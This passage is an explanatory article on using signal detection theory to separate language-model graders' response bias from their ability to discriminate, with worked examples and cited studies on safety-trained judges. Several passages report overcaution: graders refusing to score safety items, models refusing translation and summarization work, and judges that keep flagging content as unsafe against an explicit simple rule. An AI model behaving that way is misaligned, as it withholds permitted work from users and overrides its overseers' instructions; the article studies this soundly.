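# Separating response bias from discrimination ability in language model judges

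## What does it mean for a grader to detect a property rather than react to a topic?

A language model grader, or LLM judge, is a language model asked to score or label a piece of text, such as a student's essay, a forum post or another model's answer. Its verdict might be a mark out of ten, a choice between two answers, or a yes or no. Researchers first used graders as a cheap substitute for human readers when testing language models. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists other uses people now propose, including scientific peer review, marking student assignments, moderating hate speech and misinformation, hiring, and annotation for social science. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes graders that label training data, supply the reward signal for other models, and screen user requests in real time. A model trained on a grader's labels can therefore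 learn the grader's systematic errors.

Safety testing depends especially heavily on graders. In a typical safety benchmark, a tester sends potentially harmful requests to a model, a grader labels each response harmful or not harmful, and the share labelled harmful becomes the main result. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording the grader's prompt moved this share by up to 24.2 percentage points with a single grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect ranged from 39.6 points for copyright to zero for harassment.

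Most models used as graders have gone through safety training, which teaches them to avoid or decline harmful content. When such a grader answers that a text has a given property, it may have detected the property, or it may be reacting to a topic it learned to treat with caution. In the second case, it might have answered yes even if the property were absent.

### How safety training could colour a verdict

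The most direct way for a grader to react to a topic is to refuse to grade. When the developers of a small Brazilian Portuguese model tested it with a Claude grader, the grader refused to score two of the six safety items, whatever the candidate model had answered. Their paper, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), recommends recording the grader's refusals item by item, since an average score can hide them. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) dropped Claude 4.5 Sonnet from one dataset because content filtering left more than 10% of the model's verdicts unusable. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) labels refusals by combining keyword matching with human review rather than relying on a model grader alone, because the grader "might itself refuse to answer".

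A refusal leaves a visible gap in the data, but a bias in the verdicts that the grader does return would be harder to notice. Most of the evidence that safety training could produce such a bias comes from models answering requests or doing other work, rather than from grading. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the example responses used in safety training and found that including explicit refusal statements made models refuse more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Models trained on responses that gave the reasons without the refusal made this mistake less often, at comparable safety. The topic can also interfere with tasks that don't involve judging harm. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), 6.4% of translation outputs and 7.2% of summarization outputs were refusals. It seems plausible that this tendency carries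 over into grading, though these results don't establish it.

### A running example

A grader might read a question and a reply, then judge whether the reply contains a factual error. Some replies are about cooking, a neutral topic, and others are about drug overdose, a sensitive one. Both topics include replies with and without errors. A cooking reply might wrongly claim that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain than at sea level. An overdose reply might wrongly claim that naloxone reverses alcohol poisoning, when it reverses opioid overdoses.

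Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists first applied to perception, has standard names for the pieces of such a test. A reply that has the property is a signal item, and a reply that lacks it is a noise item. The "signal" here is the factual error, so a perfectly accurate reply about overdose is a noise item, however alarming its subject. Each verdict then falls into one of four cells:

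| | Grader says yes (there is an error) | Grader says no |
|---|---|---|
| Signal item (reply contains an error) | Hit | Miss |
| Noise item (reply contains no error) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of signal items that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of noise items that get a yes. The other two cells add no information, because every signal item that is not a hit is a miss, and every noise item that is not a false alarm is a correct rejection. The two rates therefore fully describe performance on a yes/no task (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). The running example requires one pair of rates for cooking and another for overdose.

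### Three graders that can look alike

Suppose three graders take this test and produce the following rates. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Grader | Cooking: hit rate | Cooking: false-alarm rate | Overdose: hit rate | Overdose: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted grader | .84 | .16 | .98 | .50 |
| Impaired grader | .84 | .16 | .98 | .98 |
| Topic reporter | .02 | .02 | .98 | .98 |

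The shifted grader detects errors on both topics. Its threshold for flagging a reply is lower on overdose, so it catches nearly every error but also flags half of the correct replies. It still flags replies with errors far more often than correct ones.

The impaired grader can detect errors in replies about cooking but not in replies about overdose, where it answers yes at the same rate whether or not the reply contains an error. It would be just as impaired if it answered no to nearly every overdose reply, or split its answers evenly. The version in the table, which answers yes to nearly all of them, is the easiest to confuse with the other graders.

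The topic reporter does not detect errors. It outputs yes for replies about overdose and no for replies about cooking. Its figures on the overdose replies are identical to the impaired grader's, so only the cooking replies distinguish the two.

If a grader can still detect errors on a sensitive topic but says yes too readily there, a tester can correct for this by requiring a more confident yes. This adjustment does not help if the grader's answers carry no information about errors. Signal detection theory measures the ability to discriminate (d′) separately from the lean toward yes or no (c).

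Psychologists faced a similar ambiguity in people. Experiments had found higher thresholds for swear words than for neutral words, and one broadly Freudian interpretation was that the mind shields itself from unpleasant material, so people perceive it less well. Stanislaw and Todorov point out another possibility: people don't expect swear words in a laboratory and would be embarrassed to report one wrongly, so they may hold back until they are sure. Bootzin and Natsoulas, in *Evidence for perceptual defense uncontaminated by response bias*, tried to remove the effect of this reluctance. They flashed a word and had the participant choose between two candidates that were either both anxiety-arousing or both neutral, so that avoiding unpleasant words in general could not favour either candidate. At an exposure of .03 seconds, people still recognised the anxiety-arousing words less accurately.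 This doesn't transfer directly to language models, but it suggests testing whether a sensitive topic impairs a judge's discrimination instead of assuming by default that it shifts the threshold.

### Why the usual checks miss the difference

A tester who mostly cares about catching errors might use only replies that contain them. All three graders would then score 98% on the overdose replies. A similar problem occurred in *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on answering questions rather than grading. It includes questions about things that don't exist and counts how often a model treats them as real. Gemma models got a perfect false-acceptance rate of 0.00 on invented medicines because they refuse to give any medical advice. Questions about real medicines would have exposed the problem by drawing the same refusals.

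*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) shows how much the interpretation of a grading experiment can depend on noise items, in a task unrelated to harm. Four graders checked whether documents were current, using a record that had gaps, and relying on the record made them miss faults they had caught from the texts alone. For Gemini and GPT-5.5, a warning that the record was incomplete, or wording that gave it less authority, restored most or all of the lost catches. Claude recovered seven of eight, but this change was not statistically significant. For these three graders, false alarms on the noise items, which were matched decoys, also rose back to about the level seen without the record, so counting only the catches would have made the change look like a pure improvement.

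Adding noise items and reporting accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is better but still not enough. The University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of teaching notes, compares two methods that are each right 80% of the time. One has a hit rate of .80 and a false-alarm rate of .20, the other .98 and .38. The second method separates signal from noise better but is also strongly biased toward yes, and the two effects cancel in the accuracy figure. In the running example, with equal numbers of right and wrong overdose replies, the shifted grader is correct on 74% of them. So is an unbiased but partly impaired grader whose hit rate has fallen to .74 and whose false-alarm rate has risen to .26.

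An unbalanced test can make even the topic reporter look competent. Suppose the test has as many cooking replies as overdose replies, and errors appear in 90% of the overdose replies but only 10% of the cooking ones. The topic reporter says yes to 98% of the overdose replies and no to 98% of the cooking replies. Those answers are usually right, so its overall accuracy is 88%. On the same test the shifted grader gets 89% and the impaired grader 86%. These scores give a tester little reason to prefer one grader over another, although the topic reporter cannot detect errors at all.

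Pooled figures can also hide a grader's failure on one kind of item. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that passed the paper's overall thresholds on 485 items. Under the stricter of two grading prompts, it picked the answer labelled as better in only 58 of 154 items on precise instruction following. A grader that fails on sensitive topics could also pass a pooled test, particularly if those topics make up a small part of it.

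Agreement with human labels is the usual evidence that a grader works. It has all of these problems too, because it is accuracy measured with the human label treated as the truth. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) give an example in *Safer or Luckier?*. If 80% of the responses that humans labelled safe contain an apology, high agreement cannot show whether the grader detects safety or has learned to associate apologies with it. They tested this by pairing each response with a copy that had an apology added at the start. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy with the apology by a net 97 percentage points. Graders that agreed more with humans were not reliably more robust to such changes.

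Chehbouni and colleagues describe this gap in terms of measurement theory. Agreement with humans is evidence of convergent validity, which means that a measure correlates with an accepted measure of the same thing. Discriminant validity concerns whether a grader can tell safety apart from things that usually accompany it, and they argue that safety graders' reliance on surface cues puts this in doubt. The topic reporter is an extreme case of that weakness. If human labellers also flag overdose replies too readily, agreement with them is misleading, because a grader scores higher by making the same mistake.

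### Factual error and harmfulness are different kinds of target

A factual error is logically independent of harm. Whether a reply about naloxone is correct has nothing to do with how upsetting or dangerous the subject is, and a tester can write correct and incorrect replies on any topic. Errors may still be more common on some topics in practice, but the tester can remove that association by choosing the items. If the false-alarm rate then rises on overdose, the topic has affected the verdicts in a way that the definition of the property does not justify. (Something else about the overdose replies, such as greater difficulty, could still be responsible.)

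Harmfulness is a harder case because it is correlated with topic. A random text about overdose is more likely to be harmful than one about cooking, so topic is a real clue, and it may be reasonable for a grader to answer yes somewhat more readily when the topic is overdose. Topic and harm are still distinct, and the human annotators behind Alloula and colleagues' main datasets recorded them separately, as a category and a level of severity. The sentence "women have historically been discriminated against" belongs to the category of violence and hate, but it is safe under the policy because it is neutral information. A good harmfulness grader has to recognize such sentences as safe even though many other examples in the same category are unsafe.

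The definition of the property also causes trouble. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* notes that a policy can define harmful content clearly and still leave a large range of cases where it is unsettled whether a text is harmful enough to remove. In those cases, a yes that looks like a false alarm may only reflect a stricter reading of the policy. There is much less room for differing interpretations when the property is a factual error, such as a wrong boiling point for water.

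*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated domains such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. Graders that relied on topic would show this pattern, because violent text tends to be recognisable from its vocabulary, while bad financial advice reads much like good financial advice. But judging financial advice also takes expertise, so a lack of knowledge would explain the result about equally well. This ambiguity is hard to avoid when the property being graded is harmfulness.

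### Aversion is a hypothesis about the cause

Calling a grader "averse" to overdose because it over-flags replies on that topic assumes a cause, but its verdicts show only how often it flags them. Even clear evidence that a grader has shifted on sensitive topics would not explain why. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), which studied false alarms in toxicity judgments, names two plausible contributors: an uneven mix of topics in the text a model first learned from, and safety training that penalises certain themes too heavily. Only the second is aversion in the sense of trained caution.

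Alloula and colleagues favour safety training as the explanation for the rigidity they observed, and one of their experiments gives this some support. They told 13 graders that only content mentioning ball sports counted as unsafe, then showed them ordinary unsafe prompts unrelated to sport. Most graders correctly called everything safe, but the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of the items wrong, even though the rule was very simple. A learned notion of danger that overrides the instructions would produce this pattern. However, the study did not compare any model with a copy without safety training, which would be the most direct test of the cause.

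A model's caution in one task may also fail to affect its verdicts. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied a fact-checking system in which Llama 3.1 8B writes a passage about a claim, uses it to search for evidence, and then gives a verdict. The model refused at least once for 94 of 500 claims when asked for passages supporting them, but for only 2 when asked for passages refuting them. Yet asking for supporting passages slightly increased "supported" verdicts, by 4 percentage points over the baseline, when reluctance that carried through to the verdicts should have reduced them. The cause of the refusals is also uncertain, because Bakke and Heggelund describe the refused claims in some places as ones the model believes to be false and in others as potentially harmful. One of their examples, that 5G causes COVID-19, is both.

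## How does signal detection theory split verdicts into ability and bias?

Signal detection theory grew out of both psychology and wartime engineering. Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026), an encyclopedia article, traces the psychological side to Gustav Fechner. In 1860 Fechner proposed that the same weight feels slightly different each time a person lifts it, so someone comparing two weights can pick the wrong one without guessing. Radar experts in the Second World War similarly had to find a few real signals amid random noise. According to *Statistical Decision Theory*, researchers at MIT and the University of Michigan merged the two approaches at about the same time in the early 1950s. Tanner and Swets (1954) then applied the combined theory to human vision in *The human use of information*. In their two experiments, people's yes and no answers tended toward the pattern that would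 earn them the most on average.

### Two distributions and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that a grader reduces each reply to a single number, the strength of the evidence that the reply contains an error. If that number exceeds a threshold, the grader reports an error. In an example from Stanislaw and Todorov, the number is visible to anyone. It is a child's score on a behaviour checklist, and a psychologist diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder when the score is 10 or more.

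A language model's evidence is usually hidden, but some studies compute a stand-in for it. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small models answer trivia questions and used the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of its own answer as the stand-in. Cacioli uses the theory to measure performance without claiming that it describes how a model works inside, which is also the safer reading for graders.

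Replies with errors produce more evidence on average than replies without them, but the two groups overlap because a subtle error may produce little evidence and a correct reply that states a surprising fact may produce a lot. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence in both groups follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same standard deviation. One pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough to test that assumption, and d′ is less trustworthy when it is false.

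### From two rates to d′ and c

The calculation needs one function, z(p), which gives the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. So z(.50) is 0, z(.80) is 0.84 and z(.20) is −0.84. z changes faster when p is near 0 or 1. Raising p from .50 to .60 adds 0.25 to z, while raising it from .95 to .99 adds 0.68.

Now measure evidence in standard deviations and put the average noise item at zero. If the false-alarm rate is .20, then 20% of the noise curve lies above the threshold, which must therefore sit 0.84 above zero. In general the threshold sits at −z(FA). By the same reasoning, the average signal item sits z(H) above the threshold. Adding the two distances gives the full distance from the average noise item to the average signal item:

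d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The midpoint between the two averages is at d′/2. Subtracting this from the position of the threshold gives the criterion:

c = −z(FA) − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

A d′ of zero means the grader cannot distinguish signal from noise at all. A negative c means the threshold lies below the midpoint, so the grader is biased toward answering yes.

Sources define c differently, so their published values are not always comparable. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors omit the minus sign, which reverses the meaning. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* measures c from the average noise item instead of the midpoint. The meaning of c also depends on which answer counts as yes. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tested whether AI agents know when not to act, "yes" means abstaining, so a positive c indicates a bias toward acting.

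The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This can easily happen with a cautious grader that flags every error in a small test. The most common repair, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, adjusts only the extreme rate; 0 becomes 0.5/n and 1 becomes (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of signal or noise items. Landy describes a less biased alternative, which always adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of signal and noise items. With either method, d′ depends on the length of the test. Under the second, a grader that catches 20 errors out of 20 gets a corrected hit rate of .976, and one that catches 200 out of 200 gets .998. If their false-alarm rates are the same, the second grader's d′ is about 0.8 higher.

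### Two graders with the same hit rate

Suppose two graders perform identically on neutral topics such as cooking, with a hit rate of .80 and a false-alarm rate of .20. On sensitive topics such as overdose, both catch 95% of the errors. (The rates are invented, and the last two columns use unrounded z-scores.)

| Replies | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral topics, both graders | .80 | .20 | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 | 0 |
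| Sensitive topics, grader A | .95 | .485 | 1.64 | −0.04 | 1.68 | −0.80 |
| Sensitive topics, grader B | .95 | .85 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.61 | −1.34 |

Grader A discriminates as well on overdose as on cooking. Its threshold has dropped by 0.80 standard deviations relative to the midpoint, which accounts for both the extra hits and the extra false alarms. Grader B is also more biased toward yes, and its d′ has fallen by almost two-thirds. A tester who looked only at hit rates would conclude that both graders had improved equally on sensitive topics.

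Simpler corrections give the wrong result for grader A. Subtracting its false-alarm rate from its hit rate gives .60 on neutral topics and .465 on sensitive ones, which makes the grader look less able on sensitive topics. Wixted argues that every such measure implies a theory of how the evidence behaves, even measures that people choose because they seem theory-free. The measure d′ also implies a theory, but its assumptions are explicit.

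If a tester could raise grader A's threshold until c was zero, the grader would go back to catching 80% of errors and flagging 20% of correct replies. Doing the same to grader B would leave it catching 62% of errors and flagging 38% of correct replies. No threshold makes B as good as A. (Whether A's *threshold* moved, or everything about overdose simply produces more evidence of error, is something these two rates cannot settle.)

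Real systems can shift in bias with almost no change in ability. *AgentAbstain* compared two generations of DeepSeek models and found that d′ barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model was about as good at separating tasks it should do from tasks it should decline, but it acted more readily. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both measures rose, d′ from 1.37 to 1.78 and c from 0.13 to 0.47. These models were agents choosing whether to act rather than graders, but d′ and c are calculated the same way for both.

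### Moving the threshold traces a curve

Since grader A's d′ is fixed, the theory predicts its rates at any other threshold. The hit rate is Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position on the normal curve back into a share.

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| +0.80 | .52 | .05 |
| 0 | .80 | .20 |
| −0.80 | .95 | .48 |
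| −1.34 | .99 | .69 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. A strict threshold puts the grader near the bottom left corner, where it flags almost nothing, and a lax one puts it near the top right, where it flags almost everything. Grader A's results on neutral and sensitive topics are two points on one curve. Grader B's result on sensitive topics falls on a lower curve. The last row of the table shows that a grader with B's criterion and A's discrimination would flag 69% of correct replies instead of 85%.

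The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises the whole curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen signal item produces more evidence than a randomly chosen noise item. Under the equal-variance model this chance follows directly from d′. The difference in evidence between the two items has an average of d′ and, because two independent sources of variation add up, a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the difference is positive is therefore:

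AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

For grader A, this gives .88 on both kinds of topic. For grader B, it gives .88 on neutral topics and .67 on sensitive ones, where chance is .50. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tested whether models can tell AI-written texts from human ones, used the reverse conversion. It computed each AUC from graded scores and then converted it to d′, which keeps the estimate independent of the model's threshold.

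### Where the noise comes from

When a person listens for a faint tone, part of the variation in evidence comes from the nervous system, so the same tone can seem louder on one trial than on the next. A language model grader may have very little such variation. Testers often set its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero, and it then gives nearly the same verdict each time it grades the same reply.

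How often repeated runs disagree at temperature zero varies widely. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four graders judge the same pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero. The chance that two runs disagreed about an item ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for the least stable combination of grader and benchmark. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and one of its 29 questions reached 50% even at temperature zero.

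A rough calculation shows how much variation between runs matters. If a grader answers yes on half of its items, and each yes is scored as 1 and each no as 0, the total variance of its verdicts is .25. The variance between runs is half the disagreement rate, so it makes up about a fifth of the total at 9.7% disagreement and almost none at 0.13%. The rest comes from differences between items. At higher temperatures, variation between runs can exceed variation between items. Earlier studies that *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites found agreement between runs above 95% at temperature 0 but as low as 70% at temperature 1. At 70% agreement, variation between runs would make up about 60% of the total variance.

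At temperature zero, then, the "noise" in a grader's d′ comes mostly from differences between items, since some errors are easier to spot than others and some correct replies look more suspicious than others. A tester could therefore raise d′ without changing the grader, by replacing subtle errors with blatant ones. Similarly, if the errors in the overdose replies were subtler than those in the cooking replies, d′ would be lower on overdose even for a grader unaffected by the topic. So d′ describes a grader with a particular prompt and set of items.

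How a tester groups the items matters just as much. The topic reporter in the running example, which says yes to overdose replies and no to cooking replies, has a d′ of zero on each topic separately. But on the unbalanced test, errors appear in 90% of the overdose replies and 10% of the cooking replies. Pooling the topics there gives the topic reporter a hit rate of .88, a false-alarm rate of .12 and a d′ of 2.39, which is higher than grader A's even though the topic reporter cannot detect errors.

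Running the grader repeatedly does not remove variation between items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if both models are deterministic, a different set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about 5, so the gap of 2 means little. Wang also found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between runs is usually the larger source of noise, because much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. It doesn't automatically cancel out in a comparison between topics, because the cooking replies and the overdose replies are different items.

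Settings can also change d′ and c. In Cacioli's study, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion and also raised the AUC by .07 to .15, although Cacioli had expected that it might only shift the threshold. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and their accuracy fell. Higher temperatures had spread out the log-probabilities used as evidence and had also changed the answers themselves. A grader reads a fixed text, so its items would not change in this way, but comparing d′ across temperatures still seems risky.

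### The best threshold is not always in the middle

It is tempting to treat c = 0 as correct and anything else as a bias to remove. But c = 0 minimises the number of mistakes only if errors appear in half of the replies, and it is the best choice overall only if a miss also costs as much as a false alarm. Landy derives the general rule, which in terms of c becomes:

best c = (1/d′) × ln[(share of noise items ÷ share of signal items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

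Suppose only 10% of replies contain errors, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and d′ is 1.68. The best c is then +1.31. At that threshold the grader catches only 32% of the replies with errors, but it flags fewer than 2% of the correct ones and gets 8% of all verdicts wrong, compared with 20% when c is zero.

The consequences of errors can push the threshold in the opposite direction. Landy gives the examples of airport baggage screeners and radiologists reading mammograms. In both jobs a miss can be disastrous, which favours a low threshold, but weapons and tumours are rare, which favours a high one. A grader checking medical advice faces a similar trade-off. If half of the overdose replies contain errors, grader A's criterion of −0.80 is optimal when a miss is about four times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is not extreme, given the harm a wrong answer about an overdose could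 do.

Grader B's criterion of −1.34 looks more biased, but it would be the best choice if a miss were only a little over twice as bad as a false alarm. The formula divides by d′, so for the same relative harm of the two errors, a grader with weaker evidence should set its criterion further from zero. A more negative c on a sensitive topic may therefore be a reasonable response to weaker evidence, and doesn't show that the grader gives more weight to avoiding misses there.

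A grader's threshold may still be poorly chosen. According to Landy, people tend to move their thresholds in the right direction when base rates or payoffs change, but not far enough. A tester can investigate whether a language model does the same by stating the base rate in the prompt. *Represented but misread* did this, telling models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. If the theory describes a model well, such a statement should change c but not d′.

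### Why a lean cannot push d′ below zero

When a grader says yes more often to noise items than to signal items, d′ is negative. A bias toward yes that applies equally to every item cannot cause this, however extreme it is. Lowering the threshold raises the hit and false-alarm rates together, and a hit rate that starts higher stays higher until both reach 100%.

The same holds for a grader that doesn't use a threshold consistently. If it ignores the text and answers yes on a fraction q of items, chosen without regard to whether they contain errors, the gap between its hit rate and false-alarm rate shrinks to (1 − q) times its original size. The gap reaches zero when q is 1, but it never changes sign.

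So a negative d′ needs another explanation, and Stanislaw and Todorov name sampling error and response confusion. Sampling error is a real possibility in small tests. A grader with no ability might flag 17 of 20 replies that contain errors and 18 of 20 that don't, for a d′ of about −0.25. In response confusion, the grader swaps its answers, which could happen if it took "yes" to mean that a reply was acceptable.

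A third possibility is that the evidence is reversed, so that it is stronger for items where the right answer is no. In *Represented but misread*, a negative d′ means that a model rates AI-written texts as less AI-like than human ones. Something similar could happen on sensitive topics if a grader reacted to frank detail about drugs and the correct overdose replies contained more of it than the wrong ones. Pooling topics can also make d′ negative. If most of the errors were in the cooking replies instead of the overdose replies, the topic reporter's pooled d′ would go from 2.39 to −2.39. In both cases, the grader is more inclined to say yes to certain items, and most of those items have no errors.

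## How often do graders raise false alarms on sensitive topics?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to report hit rates and false-alarm rates for the same grader on both sensitive and neutral topics, which would let readers calculate d′ and c for each. The closest studies make other comparisons. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) calculates both measures for models deciding whether to refuse a request, and compares families of system prompts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) calculates them for models that check recommendations, and examines whether a long record of the steps behind a recommendation makes errors harder to catch or only makes the model more likely to flag any recommendation as wrong.

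Most of the direct evidence is false-alarm rates on harmless texts. These rates matter to people whose texts are wrongly flagged, but they are consistent with both grader A, whose threshold has moved, and grader B, which has also lost much of its ability to discriminate.

### Harmless comments that graders flag

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* has the largest set of false-alarm rates. It used online comments from three datasets whose human labellers had not marked them as toxic, offensive or hateful. GPT-4o-mini sorted the comments by whether they contained insults, slurs or profanity, and GPT-4o then judged whether each one was toxic. On Civil Comments, a dataset from news sites, GPT-4o flagged 5.6% of the harmless comments without offensive terms and 48.8% of those with them. Ten other models, all fairly old by now, also raised more false alarms when offensive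 terms were present. Larger models generally raised fewer than smaller ones from the same developer.

According to the study, roughly half of GPT-4o's false alarms contain no offensive term, but with the yes/no question the share was 26%, 42% or 70%, depending on the dataset. The share was highest for Civil Comments, where 95% of the harmless comments have no offensive term, so even a low false-alarm rate on those comments produces many false alarms. Offensive words matter a great deal, but they can't explain all the false alarms.

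These rates also depend heavily on what counts as a yes. When GPT-4o rated the same comments from 1 to 5 and only a 4 or 5 counted as toxic, it flagged 0.9% of the harmless comments without offensive terms and 17.5% of those with them. When a 3 also counted, the figures rose to 15.2% and 75.5%. The gap between the two groups is steadier in standard deviations, at 1.4 to 1.7 for all three ways of counting. So offensive terms seem to add a fairly consistent amount of evidence for toxicity, at least in harmless comments.

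GPT-4o's false-alarm rate of 48.8% is almost the same as grader A's on sensitive topics. The study included only harmless comments, so it didn't measure hit rates. GPT-4o's d′ on comments with offensive terms would be 1.68, like grader A's, if it caught 95% of the toxic ones, but only 0.61, like grader B's, if it caught 72%.

Some of the false alarms are probably defensible too. On IsHate, a dataset labeled for hate speech, GPT-4o flagged 73% of the supposedly harmless comments that contained offensive terms. But GPT-4o was asked whether the comments were toxic, and an insult can be toxic without being hate speech.

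Earlier work suggested that sensitive topics can cause false alarms even without offensive words. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on implied hate speech. On two of three datasets, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B mostly had higher recall (the hit rate) than precision (the share of yes verdicts that are correct). Recall exceeds precision exactly when false alarms outnumber misses. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more balanced and tended to have slightly more misses than false alarms.

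Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to mentions of sensitive groups and topics. One of their examples is "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports a crime without expressing hatred. The imbalance was much weaker on the third dataset, whose harmless statements, they say, lack either the sensitive group or the sensitive topic. That comparison is suggestive, but the datasets also differ in other ways. The precision and recall figures also cover whole datasets, so they don't show whether the models were worse at recognising hate on particular topics.

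False-alarm rates still vary widely among newer models. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on conversations between people and AI companions. The false-alarm rate on harmless conversations ranged from 3% for one version of Qwen3-4B to 90% for Mistral Medium 3. It was 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% for GPT-5.4. These rates all come from one kind of conversation, so they can't show whether the same graders would raise fewer false alarms on a neutral topic. They do suggest that one grader's false-alarm rate is a poor predictor of another's, even when both come from the same company.

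### Does the topic itself cause the false alarms?

*Probing Association Biases* looked indirectly for topics behind the false alarms. It took harmless comments that a model had flagged, all under ten words and without offensive terms, and prompted the same model to describe the likely writer and situation of each. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described someone in a heated online debate.

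The study then used an embedding model, which represents texts as vectors so that similar meanings are close together, to compare the imagined scenario and the original comment with a list of keywords for each topic. The index for a topic is the share of comments whose scenario was closer to the keywords than the comment was, minus the share whose scenario was further away. The final measure is this index for false alarms minus the same index for harmless comments that the model did not flag. A positive value means that the topic is more characteristic of the scenarios behind false alarms.

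Debate, conspiracy and politics had strongly positive values for all three models in this part of the study, while education had a negative value. Healthcare, whose keywords include drug safety, had only a weakly positive value, even though it is the closest of these topics to the overdose replies in the running example. GPT-4 Turbo raised fewer false alarms than the other two models, but its false alarms were more strongly associated with particular topics.

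These associations don't show that the imagined topic caused the verdict. A curt comment may sound like part of an argument *and* seem toxic because it is curt. The study therefore ran a second experiment that changed the context while keeping the comment fixed. It put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments and counted how many the models rated as toxic:

| Introduction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
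|---|---|---|---|
| Something, said by someone | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Workplace, said by a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| Politics, said by a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Politics, said by a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, said by a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

This is the study's best evidence that context can cause false alarms, because the comments were identical in every condition. But the effects are small. The largest increase over the neutral introduction was 1.2 percentage points, for GPT-3.5 with a Republican speaker. That more than doubled its false-alarm rate, but the shift was only about 0.3 standard deviations. By comparison, GPT-4o's ratings of comments with and without offensive terms differed by at least 1.4 standard deviations.

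It's also doubtful how much of the effect comes from the topic. The last three introductions all mention a discussion about politics and differ only in the speaker. When the speaker was a Democrat, GPT-4's false-alarm rate was the same as with the neutral introduction, and Llama's was barely higher. A few words of introduction are a weak test of topic, though, and a text that discusses drugs throughout might have a larger effect. The study included no toxic comments, so hit rates can't be calculated.

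*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) comes closer to the ideal design because it compares both false alarms and misses in hate speech detection across the groups that the statements are about. One model, GLM, flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Much of this apparent group effect came from the content of the test items. When the study compared the same wording across groups, the excess for statements about Black people fell to 3.6 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for certain groups.

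The differences in misses persisted even with the wording fixed. If two groups have the same false-alarm rate but different hit rates, then d′ differs, which would suggest that the model is worse at detecting hatred toward some groups. However, when false alarms are rare, a change of threshold could produce nearly the same pattern. For example, if a grader has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, lowering its threshold until false alarms reach 2% would also raise hits to about 87%. The drop in misses from 20% to about 13% would be much easier to notice than one extra false alarm per hundred harmless statements.

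### What happens when a study counts misses too

Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) report both false alarms and misses for three automated harm graders in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*. In their main experiment, they asked 20 models to complete short comics whose last speech bubble contained a request. Each harmful request had a benign counterpart on the same sensitive topic. Two human annotators labelled 2,869 of the replies, including replies to plain text requests, and a third settled their disagreements.

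The graders were models built for detecting harm or for scoring answers to harmful requests, which makes them more specialised than a typical language model grader. The table converts their published error rates into d′ and c, where a hit is a harmful reply that the grader flags:

| Grader | Type of request | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmful | .817 | .100 | 2.19 | 0.19 |
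| Majority vote | Benign | .578 | .234 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| HarmBench | Harmful | .835 | .089 | 2.32 | 0.19 |
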